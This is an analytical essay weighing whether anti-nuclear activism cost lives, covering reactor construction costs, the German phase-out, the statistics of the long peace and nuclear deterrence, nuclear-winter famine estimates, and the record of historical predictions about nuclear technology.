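On these estimates, the risk of another Fukushima does not justify the closures. At $12 billion a year, bringing them forward costs about $250 billion over 21 years. The highest estimate of the cost of the Fukushima accident is $750 billion, so the closures would break even only if they prevented a one-in-three chance of such an accident in Germany over that period. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that there is a 50 per cent chance of one somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 per cent of the world's reactors, which makes its own chance over 21 years about 1 per cent at most. Even if the closures cost €3 billion a year, the chance would have to be roughly one in ten for them to break even.

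Campaigners give higher death tolls. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by the pro-nuclear group WePlanet, attributes 24,000 premature deaths to the phase-out by March 2026. The economists' estimate is more reliable, and even that lower figure counts against the policy. But it concerns the closure of existing reactors, which are cheap to run and whose output existing coal plants can replace the same day. Most of the activists Aaronson has in mind were trying to stop new reactors, when utilities had years to choose an alternative and had not yet paid for construction.

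### Why construction slowed

*Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017) reports how much the cost of building a reactor changed each time total capacity doubled. In the United States, the cost fell by 23 per cent per doubling until the late 1960s, then rose by 94 per cent per doubling.

Lang then estimated how many deaths nuclear power could have prevented if construction had not slowed. If the industry had kept adding 30 gigawatts a year after 1985, its rate at the time, the extra reactors could have replaced 69,000 TWh of coal power by 2015 and prevented 4.2 million deaths. If construction had kept accelerating as it did from 1960 to 1976, they could have prevented 9.5 million. The second figure is hard to believe. It requires six times the nuclear capacity the world had in 2015, and at the old learning rate an American reactor would then have cost less than 5 per cent of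 its actual price. Lang also assumes 60 deaths per TWh of coal power, about twice Kharecha and Hansen's rate. At their rate, the first scenario would have prevented about 2 million deaths.

Neither scenario shows how much of the loss was due to protest. Lang suspects that safety fears, "fanned by the anti-nuclear protest movement", were a root cause, but he does not study causes. His dates only partly fit Aaronson's account of activists in the 1970s and 1980s. American costs started rising in the late 1960s, when the movement was a few years old. Worldwide, construction starts peaked in 1976, three years before the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania and ten years before Chernobyl.

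Utilities also needed fewer new plants. American electricity demand had been growing by about 7 per cent a year, fast enough to double every decade. After the oil shock of 1973 the growth rate fell by more than half, and utilities cancelled plants they had ordered when they expected the faster growth to continue.

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. They found much smaller increases in many places outside the United States, and falling costs in some. Lang calculates a learning rate of 33 per cent in South Korea since 1972, although few independent auditors have checked the Korean figures. These differences suggest that reactors do not inevitably become more expensive as engineers learn about their hazards, and that national policy and management matter a good deal.

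Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, accuse Lovering and her co-authors of selecting their data and of leaving out interest on the money borrowed during construction. Lang uses the same data, so the objections apply to him too. Interest is a large omission. If a utility spends evenly over the construction period and borrows at 10 per cent, a realistic rate for the early 1980s, interest adds about 28 per cent to the cost of a plant that takes five years to build and about 87 per cent to the cost of one that takes twelve. According to *Can America Build Nuclear Again*, from the Washington think tank AEI, American reactors under construction at the time of Three Mile Island took roughly 13 to 17 years. A lawsuit or a new rule that delayed a plant therefore added far more to its cost when interest rates were high,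 and that added cost can't be neatly divided between the effects of activism and those of central bank policy.

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence on where the money went. It splits the cost of a standard American plant into 61 items and compares 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering offices and site supervision, accounted for 72 per cent of the increase. According to a government cost database from 1988, the causes were the growing number of safety rules, the constant redesign they required, and low morale. Builders were also badly organised. In one survey, workers at nuclear sites were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for tools and materials.

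Eash-Gates and colleagues also examined the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor, whose cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30 per cent of the increase directly to safety inspectors and procedures interfering with the work. Another 30 per cent came from research and redesign, some of which was also for safety, so safety accounts for at least 30 per cent of the increase. Most of the rest came from a decline in on-site performance that no rule required. The building is only a few per cent of a plant's cost, however, and activism can't be blamed for all of the safety-related increase, since regulators would have tightened some rules after Three Mile Island without any protests.

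There is some direct evidence that politics raised costs. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) compares American states and finds that nuclear plants cost more to build where politics was more environmentalist, while coal plants did not. It also notes that many leading environmental thinkers openly preferred coal, at least as a temporary fuel. This is a correlation, and the paper calls its evidence suggestive, but we would expect this pattern if Aaronson is right.

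Activists also had help from the fossil fuel industry. Qian (2023), in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, finds that the Chernobyl accident slowed the growth of nuclear power mainly by delaying construction in democracies, especially those with large fossil fuel reserves. A later version of this research, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), finds that fossil fuel companies and coal miners in America and Britain used the disaster to lobby against new reactors. More recent American closures have more to do with prices. Merrifield (2020), a former nuclear regulator, told Congress that cheap gas and subsidised renewables were to blame for many of them.

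Activism was therefore one substantial cause among several. It probably mattered most in the United States and Germany. It did more damage because demand was weak, borrowing was expensive and builders were inefficient.

### The link with weapons

None of these calculations includes nuclear weapons. Kharecha and Hansen leave out deaths that might result from the spread of weapons material because they think the number is too uncertain to estimate meaningfully. The activists, however, gave proliferation as one of their main reasons for opposing nuclear power.

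Civilian nuclear technology can help a country build weapons. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs, and used reactor fuel contains plutonium that a chemical plant can extract. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. But most countries with nuclear power stations have never built a weapon, and a government that wants one can use a dedicated military reactor or enrichment plant, as the first nuclear powers did. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also offers help with civilian technology to countries that renounce weapons and accept inspections. So with less nuclear power in the world, fewer countries might have been able to make bombs, but fewer might also have accepted inspections.

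Even a small increase in the risk of nuclear war could mean that nuclear power has done more harm than good. If nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths and a nuclear war would kill 100 million people, then raising the probability of war by about 1.8 percentage points would cancel the benefit. There is no good evidence on whether civilian nuclear power raised the risk by that much.

### How much of Aaronson's claim survives

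Leaving war aside, building more reactors in place of coal plants would very likely have saved lives. Looser regulation might have led to more accidents, as Aaronson's critics suggested, but it would take 500 accidents with 4,000 deaths each to cancel out the 2 million lives saved in Lang's steadier scenario. The margin is narrower if economic damage is included. If each life is valued at $7.9 million, the damage from about 21 accidents, each at the highest estimated cost of Fukushima, would equal the value of those 2 million lives.

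Aaronson's claim that the activists "created the conditions for the climate catastrophe of today" is much too strong. Fossil fuels emitted about 840 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 1971 and 2009. More nuclear power would have avoided 69 billion tonnes by 2015 in Lang's steadier scenario, and 174 billion in his extreme one, in which reactors could have replaced all the world's coal power from about 2000. Most of the warming would have happened anyway, because cars, furnaces and factories also burn fossil fuels.

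The activists are also responsible for only part of the shortfall. If, for illustration, they caused a third of it in the steadier scenario, their share would be about 660,000 deaths and 23 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or less than 3 per cent of those fossil fuel emissions. On that assumption they did great harm, but mostly through air pollution, which Aaronson does not mention.

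## Whether nuclear weapons have made the world safer

The effect of nuclear weapons could outweigh everything reactors have done. Kharecha and Hansen credit nuclear power with preventing about 1.84 million deaths in four decades, while the Second World War killed roughly 73 million people in six years. If fear of nuclear weapons has prevented another war on that scale, the weapons have saved far more lives than reactors have, but they could also cause a war that kills billions.

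A simple sum shows what we would need to know. Suppose that without nuclear weapons the great powers would fight one war every 50 years, and that each war would kill 80 million people. By preventing these wars, the weapons save an average of 1.6 million lives a year. Suppose also that a nuclear war would kill 5 billion people. The weapons then save lives on balance only if the yearly risk of nuclear war is below this level:

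Break-even risk = 1.6 million ÷ 5 billion = 0.032 per cent a year

That is about one nuclear war every 3,100 years. Whether nuclear weapons have made the world safer depends on how many wars they prevent, how likely a nuclear war is and how many people it would kill, and there is serious disagreement about all three.

### Explanations of the long peace

The United States and the Soviet Union spent more than forty years preparing to fight each other and never did. In 1986 the historian John Lewis Gaddis called this the long peace. There were plenty of wars elsewhere, but he credited the Cold War with the century's "longest period of stability in relations among the great powers" (quoted in International Policy Digest). He thought nuclear weapons were part of the reason. He argued, as E-International Relations summarises it, that leaders go to war when they are optimistic about it, and that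 nuclear weapons made such optimism difficult.

According to The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz believed that the probability of major war between nuclear-armed states "approaches zero", and he welcomed the gradual spread of the weapons. His opponent Scott Sagan looked at South Asia and expected deterrence to fail eventually.

Quillette's 2026 essay *Creators and Destroyers of Worlds* restates the case for deterrence. It estimates that a third world war fought without nuclear weapons might kill more than 90 million people, because the death toll roughly tripled from the first world war to the second and weapons have improved since. Two wars are weak evidence of a trend. The essay also suggests that NATO might now be at war with Russia over Ukraine if Russia had no nuclear weapons. That may be true, but the same weapons may have made Russia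 more willing to invade, since it could expect NATO to stay out.

All these arguments depend on the assumption that there would have been a world war without the bomb. In 1988 the political scientist John Mueller challenged that assumption in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*. He argued that people who had lived through the Second World War already dreaded another. The only two countries capable of starting one were the big winners of the last, and neither had a grievance worth such a war. Soviet doctrine emphasized subversion and revolution over invasion, and both sides believed that a small conflict could easily grow into an intolerable one.

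Mueller also argued that American industry was enough of a deterrent. During the war the United States had supplied the Soviet Union with more than 400,000 trucks and 16 million pairs of boots while fighting on two fronts. Even if Stalin could have overrun Western Europe, he could not have stopped the United States from mobilising and wearing him down, as it had worn down Japan.

One difficulty for Mueller is that the memory of the First World War did not prevent the Second. He replies that Germany and Japan wanted more territory, whereas after 1945 the powers that could have started a world war were content with what they had. This is a plausible account of the Cold War, but it makes peace depend on the great powers staying content, and nuclear weapons matter most when one of them becomes dissatisfied.

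The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker also wrote that the nuclear threat "deserves little credit for the Long Peace". Engelsberg Ideas' *Can nuclear deterrence preserve the Long Peace between major powers?* disputes this. If Pinker and Mueller are right, the weapons save almost nobody, and any risk of nuclear war makes their expected net impact negative. Mueller thought this risk was very small too, so on his view the weapons may not matter much either way.

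### Comparing pairs of countries

The Cold War was a single case, so some researchers have compared many pairs of countries instead. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that the odds of war fall steeply when both countries have nuclear weapons, but rise when only one does. Bell and Miller (2013), in *A replicated study on nuclear proliferation shows the critical necessity of reviewing*, reported that a computational error had exaggerated his estimate of the deterrent effect by a factor of several million. Their full reanalysis, *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), found that pairs of nuclear-armed countries were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs.

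This does not show that deterrence fails. Nine nuclear-armed countries make only 36 pairs, and war is rare between any two countries, so a single case can change the result. India and Pakistan fought a limited war in 1999, a year after both tested nuclear weapons. Countries also tend to build the bomb because they expect conflict, which could hide a real deterrent effect. Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, redid Bell and Miller's analysis using other methods to account for differences between pairs, and found that nuclear-armed countries are less likely to become targets in military disputes.

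Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, find that pairs of nuclear-armed countries are significantly more likely to engage in indirect conflict, in which they fight through others. Deaths in such wars count against nuclear weapons to the extent that the wars would not have happened without them, but these deaths are unlikely to decide whether the weapons have made the world safer. Even 10 million extra deaths since 1945 would average about 120,000 a year, less than a tenth of the 1.6 million lives a year that the weapons save in the opening sum.

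### How long a peace must last

Before asking what caused the long peace, we should ask whether it could have happened by chance. Most wars are small and a few are enormous, so long periods can pass without an enormous one.

In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) restates the results of his 2018 study of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The sizes of the larger wars follow a power law, so very large wars are less rare than we might expect. He estimates that wars above a given size are only about 3.4 times as common as wars above ten times that size.

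Clauset defined a large war as one in the top quarter by size, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and only five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. To test whether this could be chance, he kept the starting dates of all 95 wars and repeatedly gave each a size drawn at random from the historical list. Of these simulated histories, 62 per cent contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as 1940 to 2003. The violence of 1914 to 1939 was more unusual, as only 11 per cent of the simulations matched it.

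He then calculated how long the peace would have to continue before it counted as a break in the pattern by the usual statistical standard. If large wars kept occurring at the post-war rate, it would take about 100 years from 2003. Even with no large wars, it would take only a few decades less. In Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, Clauset gives a range of 100 to 140 years and says that a model with information on who was fighting, where and why might shorten the wait.

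Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, reached a similar conclusion from 565 conflicts over two thousand years. The average gap between conflicts with more than 5 million deaths was 93 years, so sixty years without one proved little. If such conflicts occur at random, a gap of at least sixty years has about a 52 per cent chance. But when Cirillo and Taleb scaled each death toll to today's world population, the average gap fell to 35 years, which lowers that chance to about 18 per cent. This is more suggestive of a change, but still well above the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance.

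The Mershon Center's *An End to War?* summarises a simpler calculation that the political scientist Bear Braumoeller made against Pinker. Over five centuries, Braumoeller counted an average of two wars per century that engulfed the international system, which implies a 2 per cent chance of one each year. The chance of 70 years without one is 0.98 to the 70th power, or 24 per cent. It falls below 5 per cent only after about 150 years. Braumoeller also objected to measuring war by deaths per head of world population, because that figure falls whenever population grows faster than war deaths.

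None of these tests rules out a change. In *After the Hemoclysm*, Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel argue that the data Clauset used make the nineteenth century look too peaceful, because before the First World War a conflict counted only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. China therefore appears to be at peace until 1884, despite the Opium Wars. Using a newer list of 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011, they found a rate of about 1.34 a year up to 1950. At that rate, there would have been about 82 wars in the next 61 years, but there were 49. If the rate had not fallen, the chance of so few would be less than one in 10,000.

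The same calculation predicts 40 wars above the median size of about 4,200 soldiers killed. There were 28, a result with a probability of slightly more than 3 per cent. The evidence on the largest wars is ambiguous, because there are so few that a real decline would be hard to detect. Even for wars above the median size, the test would miss a 30 per cent fall more than half the time. The largest wars matter most for the sum, since one of them can kill more people than hundreds of small ones.

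Even a proven decline would not show whether nuclear weapons caused it. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) finds that the most likely turning point is 1950. Spagat and colleagues connect that date with the Korean War, which showed both sides how dangerous it was to challenge the other's territory. But the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and nuclear weapons were nearly used in the Korean War. Because the lesson of Korea and the fear of the bomb emerged at about the same time, we cannot use the dates to separate their effects.

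These statistics also suggest that the opening sum overstates the benefit of nuclear weapons. Clauset's model implies a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War about once every 161 years. If nuclear weapons prevented one war of 80 million deaths in that time, they would save about 500,000 lives a year instead of 1.6 million, and the break-even risk would fall to 0.01 per cent. But Cirillo and Taleb calculate that past averages understate the expected size of a war, often by a factor of two or more, because the record is too short to include the worst wars that could happen.

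### Near misses

In October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo and had lost contact with Moscow. By some accounts its captain wanted to fire, and another officer talked him out of it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were approaching. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve many more and correctly reported a malfunction. In 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack, and President Yeltsin activated the briefcase from which he could order a nuclear strike.

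Pessimists conclude from these incidents that peace has depended on luck. Optimists point out that somebody stopped the escalation every time. Both readings are reasonable, because the risk depends on how likely each incident was to lead to war, and nobody can observe that. With one serious incident every ten years, the yearly risk stays below the break-even level of 0.032 per cent only if each incident has less than about a one in 300 chance of causing a nuclear war. At one in 100, the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent, about three times the break-even level. We cannot infer from Petrov's decision how many officers in his place would have decided differently, or how many of their superiors would have believed the warning.

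### Estimates of the yearly risk

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, is the largest survey of forecasts of nuclear risk. In it, 110 specialists in nuclear weapons policy and 41 superforecasters, people with top records in short-range forecasting tournaments, estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median was 5 per cent among the specialists and 1 per cent among the superforecasters, or about 0.25 and 0.05 per cent a year if spread evenly over the period.

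The higher estimates relied on conflicts between nuclear powers, the spread of weapons and the weakening of arms control. The lower ones relied on the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945, the rationality of most leaders and better safeguards against accidents. Some participants also doubted that a nuclear conflict would kill as many as 10 million people, which would require attacks on major cities.

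Both medians are above the break-even risk of 0.032 per cent, but that figure assumes a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people, while the survey's threshold is 10 million deaths. If the weapons save 1.6 million lives a year, then at the specialists' 0.25 per cent they do more harm than good only if the average catastrophe kills more than about 650 million people. At the superforecasters' 0.05 per cent, it would have to kill more than about 3.3 billion. So people who agree on how many wars the weapons prevent can still disagree about whether they do more good than harm.

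Individual estimates also varied widely around the medians. A quarter of the specialists gave 1 per cent or less, and another quarter gave 18.5 per cent or more. Specialists gave a 1.3 per cent chance of a launch in response to a false alarm before 2030, thirteen times the superforecasters' figure. The annual risks implied by earlier surveys range from 0.05 to 2.2 per cent, partly because the surveys asked about different events. *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a forecasting project from 2022, gave a 0.35 per cent chance that a full-scale nuclear war would begin that year, and its forecasters thought the Cold War had been about as dangerous. They considered an accident or a false alarm the most likely route to nuclear escalation.

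Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a more extreme case. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. Their highest estimate was four million times the lowest. Estimates that far apart are little use in deciding whether a risk is above or below 0.032 per cent. The survey's medians are more useful because they combine many people's judgements, but people who rely on the same theories and history can all make the same mistakes.

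The risk can also change. The specialists in the survey thought that six policies together would halve the chance of catastrophe. These included secure communications between all the nuclear-armed governments and reviews of how a launch might happen by mistake. If they are right, whether the same arsenals do more good than harm could depend on the precautions governments take.

### Famine after a nuclear war

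The figure of 5 billion deaths comes mostly from hunger. Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock*, estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. The mechanism, which people call nuclear winter, has several steps:

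1. Nuclear explosions set cities on fire.
2. The fires lift soot into the upper atmosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out.
3. The soot spreads around the world and blocks sunlight for years.
4. The surface cools, and harvests fail even in countries that took no part in the war.

Xia and colleagues modelled six nuclear wars that would produce 5 million to 150 million tonnes of soot, and their effects on crops, fishing and livestock. Measures such as wasting less food helped only a little. Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* describes the figure of 5 billion deaths as a worst case.

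Critics mainly dispute how much soot would rise high enough to cause a nuclear winter. In 2018, scientists at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and concluded that too little would. Robock and others replied that the simulation included far too little material to burn. Nobody can settle this with an experiment, and the largest fires on record are much smaller than the ones in the models. The number of deaths would also depend on whether countries with food to spare exported it and how quickly farmers could switch to hardier crops.

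The table shows how the break-even risk changes with the number of deaths in a nuclear war and in the wars that the weapons prevent.

| Wars prevented | Deaths in a nuclear war | Break-even yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 80 million deaths every 50 years | 5 billion | 0.032% |
| 80 million deaths every 50 years | 2 billion | 0.08% |
| 80 million deaths every 50 years | 100 million | 1.6% |
| 80 million deaths every 161 years | 5 billion | 0.01% |
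| None | Any number | 0% |

Nuclear weapons could save lives on balance even if nuclear war were quite likely, provided the war didn't cause a global famine. If it did, the chance of war would have to be extremely low for the weapons to save lives on balance. These figures count only the people killed, so they would be lower still if a nuclear war also did lasting damage to humanity's future.

### What eighty-one years can rule out

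The world has gone 81 years without a nuclear war. If the yearly risk were constant at p, the chance of this would be (1 − p) to the 81st power. That chance falls below 5 per cent when p is above about 3.6 per cent, so at the usual 95 per cent confidence level the record rules out only higher risks. This limit is more than 100 times the break-even risk in the opening calculation and more than twice the highest figure in the table.

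Lower risks are consistent with the record. The chance of 81 years without a nuclear war is 97 per cent at a yearly risk of 0.032 per cent, 82 per cent at 0.25 per cent and 44 per cent at 1 per cent. We therefore cannot tell from the record whether the expected net impact of the weapons is positive or negative. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the risk is below 0.032 per cent, we would need more than 9,000 years without a nuclear war. The risk must also have been much higher in October 1962 than in most months since, so the record only limits its average.

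If nuclear weapons have prevented even one world war, they have probably saved many more lives so far than they have taken, even if keeping them was a terrible gamble. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* says that "we don't really know why we have never had a thermonuclear war".

### Why survivors see a biased sample

The record may be even weaker evidence than these figures imply, because some outcomes would leave nobody to study it. Suppose there were 1,000 copies of the world in 1945, each with a 3 per cent risk of nuclear war every year. After 81 years, about 85 of them would have avoided nuclear war. If nuclear war killed everyone, all surviving historians would live in those 85 worlds and see a record of 81 years without it. They would see the same record if the risk were close to zero, so they could not use it to tell whether their world had been safe or lucky.

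But a nuclear war would probably not kill everyone. Even in the worst case that Xia and colleagues modelled, about 3 billion of the world's 8 billion people would survive, and they would know that there had been a war. Suppose we treat ourselves as a random draw from all the people alive in the 1,000 worlds, ignoring later births. At a 3 per cent risk, about 20 per cent of those people would live in a world that had not had a nuclear war, compared with 99 per cent at a risk of 0.032 per cent. We would therefore be about 5 times as likely to observe peace at the lower risk. Without any correction for survivorship, the ratio would be about 11 to 1, so the bias weakens the evidence for the lower risk but leaves a good deal of it.

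Some philosophers would not make the correction. They argue that a person's own existence is also evidence that the world is safer, because more people are alive in safer worlds, and that counting this evidence exactly cancels the correction.

Survivorship also makes almost no difference to the evidence about smaller events. Nearly everyone would have survived a single bomb on a battlefield and could have recorded it, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. That is ordinary evidence that leaders are reluctant to use even one, and some reason to think a full-scale war is unlikely. But it covers the same 81 years, so by itself it cannot rule out a 3 per cent yearly chance that somebody will use one.

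## What people predicted about nuclear technology

Aaronson uses the antinuclear activists as a warning against confidence. The warning is stronger if nobody at the time could have judged nuclear technology correctly, because if other people foresaw its effects, the activists may simply have reasoned badly. From 1914 onwards, novelists, physicists, officials and a president made predictions about the technology, many with a date or a number, that we can now compare with what happened.

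### The bomb and the arms race

H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in *The World Set Free*, a novel he wrote in 1913 and published in 1914. In it, scientists learn to make elements radioactive in 1933, and a war with atomic bombs follows in the 1950s. Bodanski (2004), in *Nuclear Power Development*, credits him with the exact year of the discovery, but Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie announced it in January 1934, so Wells was off by a few weeks. He was less accurate about other details. His airmen drop the bombs by hand, the bombs go on exploding for weeks, and the survivors set up a world government.

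Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, made both optimistic and pessimistic predictions about nuclear energy. According to Gielecki and Hewlett's *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, he thought in 1904 that anyone who could control radioactive decay would get enormous energy from tiny amounts of matter. On 11 September 1933 he told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He was right about the experiments he was discussing, which fired protons at atoms and used far more energy than they released, but wrong to dismiss atomic power in general.

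Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in *The Times*, and by his own account it annoyed him into looking for a way round the problem. He had read Wells's novel the year before. He thought of a chain reaction, in which a nucleus hit by one neutron would release two more. Each of those could strike another nucleus, so the number of reactions would double at every step. After 80 doublings there would be about 10²⁴ reactions, roughly one for every atom in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and gave it to the British Admiralty in 1936 to keep it secret (Ord 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*). But he did not know which element would work, and he made little progress until the discovery of fission in uranium in December 1938.

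So Szilard foresaw the essential mechanism five years before it was practical. But anyone else in 1933 would have had trouble knowing whether to believe him, an obscure refugee with no working experiment, or Rutherford, the leading authority on the atom.

By 1940 predictions were much more specific. Francis Perrin, a French physicist, had estimated that a chain reaction would need 44 tons of uranium. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Birmingham, estimated that a pound or two of nearly pure uranium-235 would be enough. The true figure for a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms, more than 50 times their estimate, but they were right that an aircraft could carry the bomb. In March they sent the British government a memorandum proposing a 5-kilogram bomb with the force of several thousand tons of dynamite. The Hiroshima bomb used 64 kilograms of enriched uranium and had the force of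 about 13,000 tons of TNT. They also predicted that fallout would kill large numbers of civilians and that shelters would be useless. Five years before the first nuclear weapon was built, they described nuclear deterrence, writing that the best reply to a German bomb would be "a counter-threat with a similar bomb".

The Franck report of 11 June 1945, which Szilard and other Manhattan Project scientists signed, warned that America could not keep the bomb to itself "for more than a few years" and that an arms race was certain without international control (quoted in Dynomight, *Maybe there's a pattern here?*). There was no such control, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Other well-placed people overestimated how long this would take. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years. In July 1949 the CIA still considered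 mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb.

Experts could also misjudge the physics after years of practice. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. In *Which Future?*, the physicist Nielsen (2026) describes how the designers expected 6 megatons and got 15. The fuel contained two kinds of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6 to make tritium, which fuses and releases energy, and assumed that lithium-7 would do nothing, but it made tritium too. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

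The designers had left out a whole reaction, so a wider margin of error on the lithium-6 calculation would not have covered the mistake. Eight years earlier, physicists had correctly calculated that a thermonuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Nielsen is glad that the mistake was about lithium and not about the atmosphere.

### Cost and scale

In July 1941 the British committee that followed up the Frisch-Peierls memorandum predicted that 10 kilograms of uranium-235 would give an explosion equal to 3,600 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb used five or six times as much uranium-235 and was about four times as powerful, so the estimate per kilogram was good. But the committee thought a plant making ten bombs a year would cost only $20 million. Ord calculates that the American plants cost more than 40 times as much, and that the running cost per bomb was about 70 times the estimate.

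The most famous bad prediction about reactors was also about price. On 16 September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told a dinner of science writers that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". In *Too Cheap to Meter*, a history of the phrase published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Thomas Wellock finds evidence against the claim by the industry's defenders that Strauss meant fusion, then a secret programme he could not mention. The speech is about fission, and Strauss's papers contain no sign that he had fusion in mind. When a reporter asked him a few days later about commercial power from "atomic piles", he repeated the prediction and said the day might be close at hand. When he revealed the fusion programme in 1955, he called it a very long-range prospect.

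But Strauss had told his audience that he was speaking for himself, and the electricity industry did not believe him. The president of one utility called the idea "a myth", since fuel was only a small part of a customer's bill. Even free fuel would have left most of the bill to pay. Strauss's prediction is therefore poor evidence of what experts expected in 1954.

Official projections of reactor capacity are better evidence of what experts expected, and they were far too high. The table compares some of them with actual capacity. A gigawatt (GW) is about the output of one large reactor.

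| Year of forecast | What it covered | Forecast (GW) | Outcome (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | United States, 1980 | 40 | about 52 |
| 1971 | United States, 1980 | 151 | about 52 |
| 1974 | United States, 1980 | 102 | about 52 |
| 1972 | United States, 2000 | 825–1,500 | 98 |
| 1974 | World, 2000 | 3,600, at most 5,300 | about 350 |
| 1980 | World, 2000 | 1,030–1,650 | about 350 |

*Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, a 1975 article by Goodman and Krymm in the bulletin of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), is the source of the forecasts for 1980. The oldest forecast was the most accurate. Forecasters raised their numbers as utilities ordered reactors, and even the last forecast, made six years ahead, was about twice the outcome. Giving a range did not help much, since the lowest world figure for 2000 that the AEC published in 1974 was 2,450 GW, seven times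 the outcome. By 1980 the IAEA had cut its own projection by more than half, but it was still at least three times the outcome.

Goodman and Krymm had sensible reasons for their forecast. Oil had just quadrupled in price, and by their figures nuclear fuel would cost a quarter as much as oil for the same electricity. The savings would cover a reactor's extra construction cost within three or four years. They also named finance, regulation and public acceptance as the main obstacles, but could not put numbers on them. Their main projection still had reactors making up nearly 40 per cent of the world's generating capacity by 2000.

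Nuclear forecasters were not unusually bad. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences describes 1970s forecasts of how much energy Americans would use in 2000. Almost all were much too high, because they assumed energy use would keep growing as it had when oil was cheap. Amory Lovins, a critic of nuclear power, came closer than the official experts, although he was trying to show that a future powered by renewables was possible rather than to extrapolate current trends. He got the total right, but renewables supplied far less of it than he hoped.

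### Warnings about proliferation and war

At his news conference of 21 March 1963, President Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that, "unless we are successful", there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. Later he spoke of the possibility of 15, 20 or 25. He was trying to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests, and he was describing what might happen if he failed. People often say that he predicted 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) omits the words "unless we are successful" when it quotes him, but the Medford Mail Tribune (1963) printed them.

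By 1975 six countries had tested nuclear weapons or devices, and Israel probably had weapons it did not admit to. There are nine nuclear powers now. But the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States agreed a partial test ban within five months of the news conference, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. In the 1970s American pressure stopped weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. Kennedy's warning may have been wrong, or it may have fairly described a future that governments then took steps to avoid.

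The novelist and physicist C. P. Snow made a bolder prediction in a speech to American scientists in December 1960. He said that without an agreement to restrict nuclear weapons, China and several other states would have them within six years, and within ten at most some of the bombs would go off through accident, folly or madness. He called this a certainty, whereas making an agreement carried only a risk. His prediction is sometimes reported, slightly inaccurately, as a claim that nuclear war was nearly certain within ten years.

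China tested a bomb in 1964, but no nuclear weapon exploded by accident or in war in the ten years after the speech. Snow could also argue that his condition was not met because of the test ban, but that excuse is weaker in his case. The treaty allowed underground testing, and the world's stockpile more than tripled between 1960 and 1986. The arms race he feared went ahead, and he was wrong to think an explosion was certain to follow. A warning of serious danger would have been consistent with what happened, because even at a risk of 5 per cent a year, the chance of getting through ten years safely is about 60 per cent.

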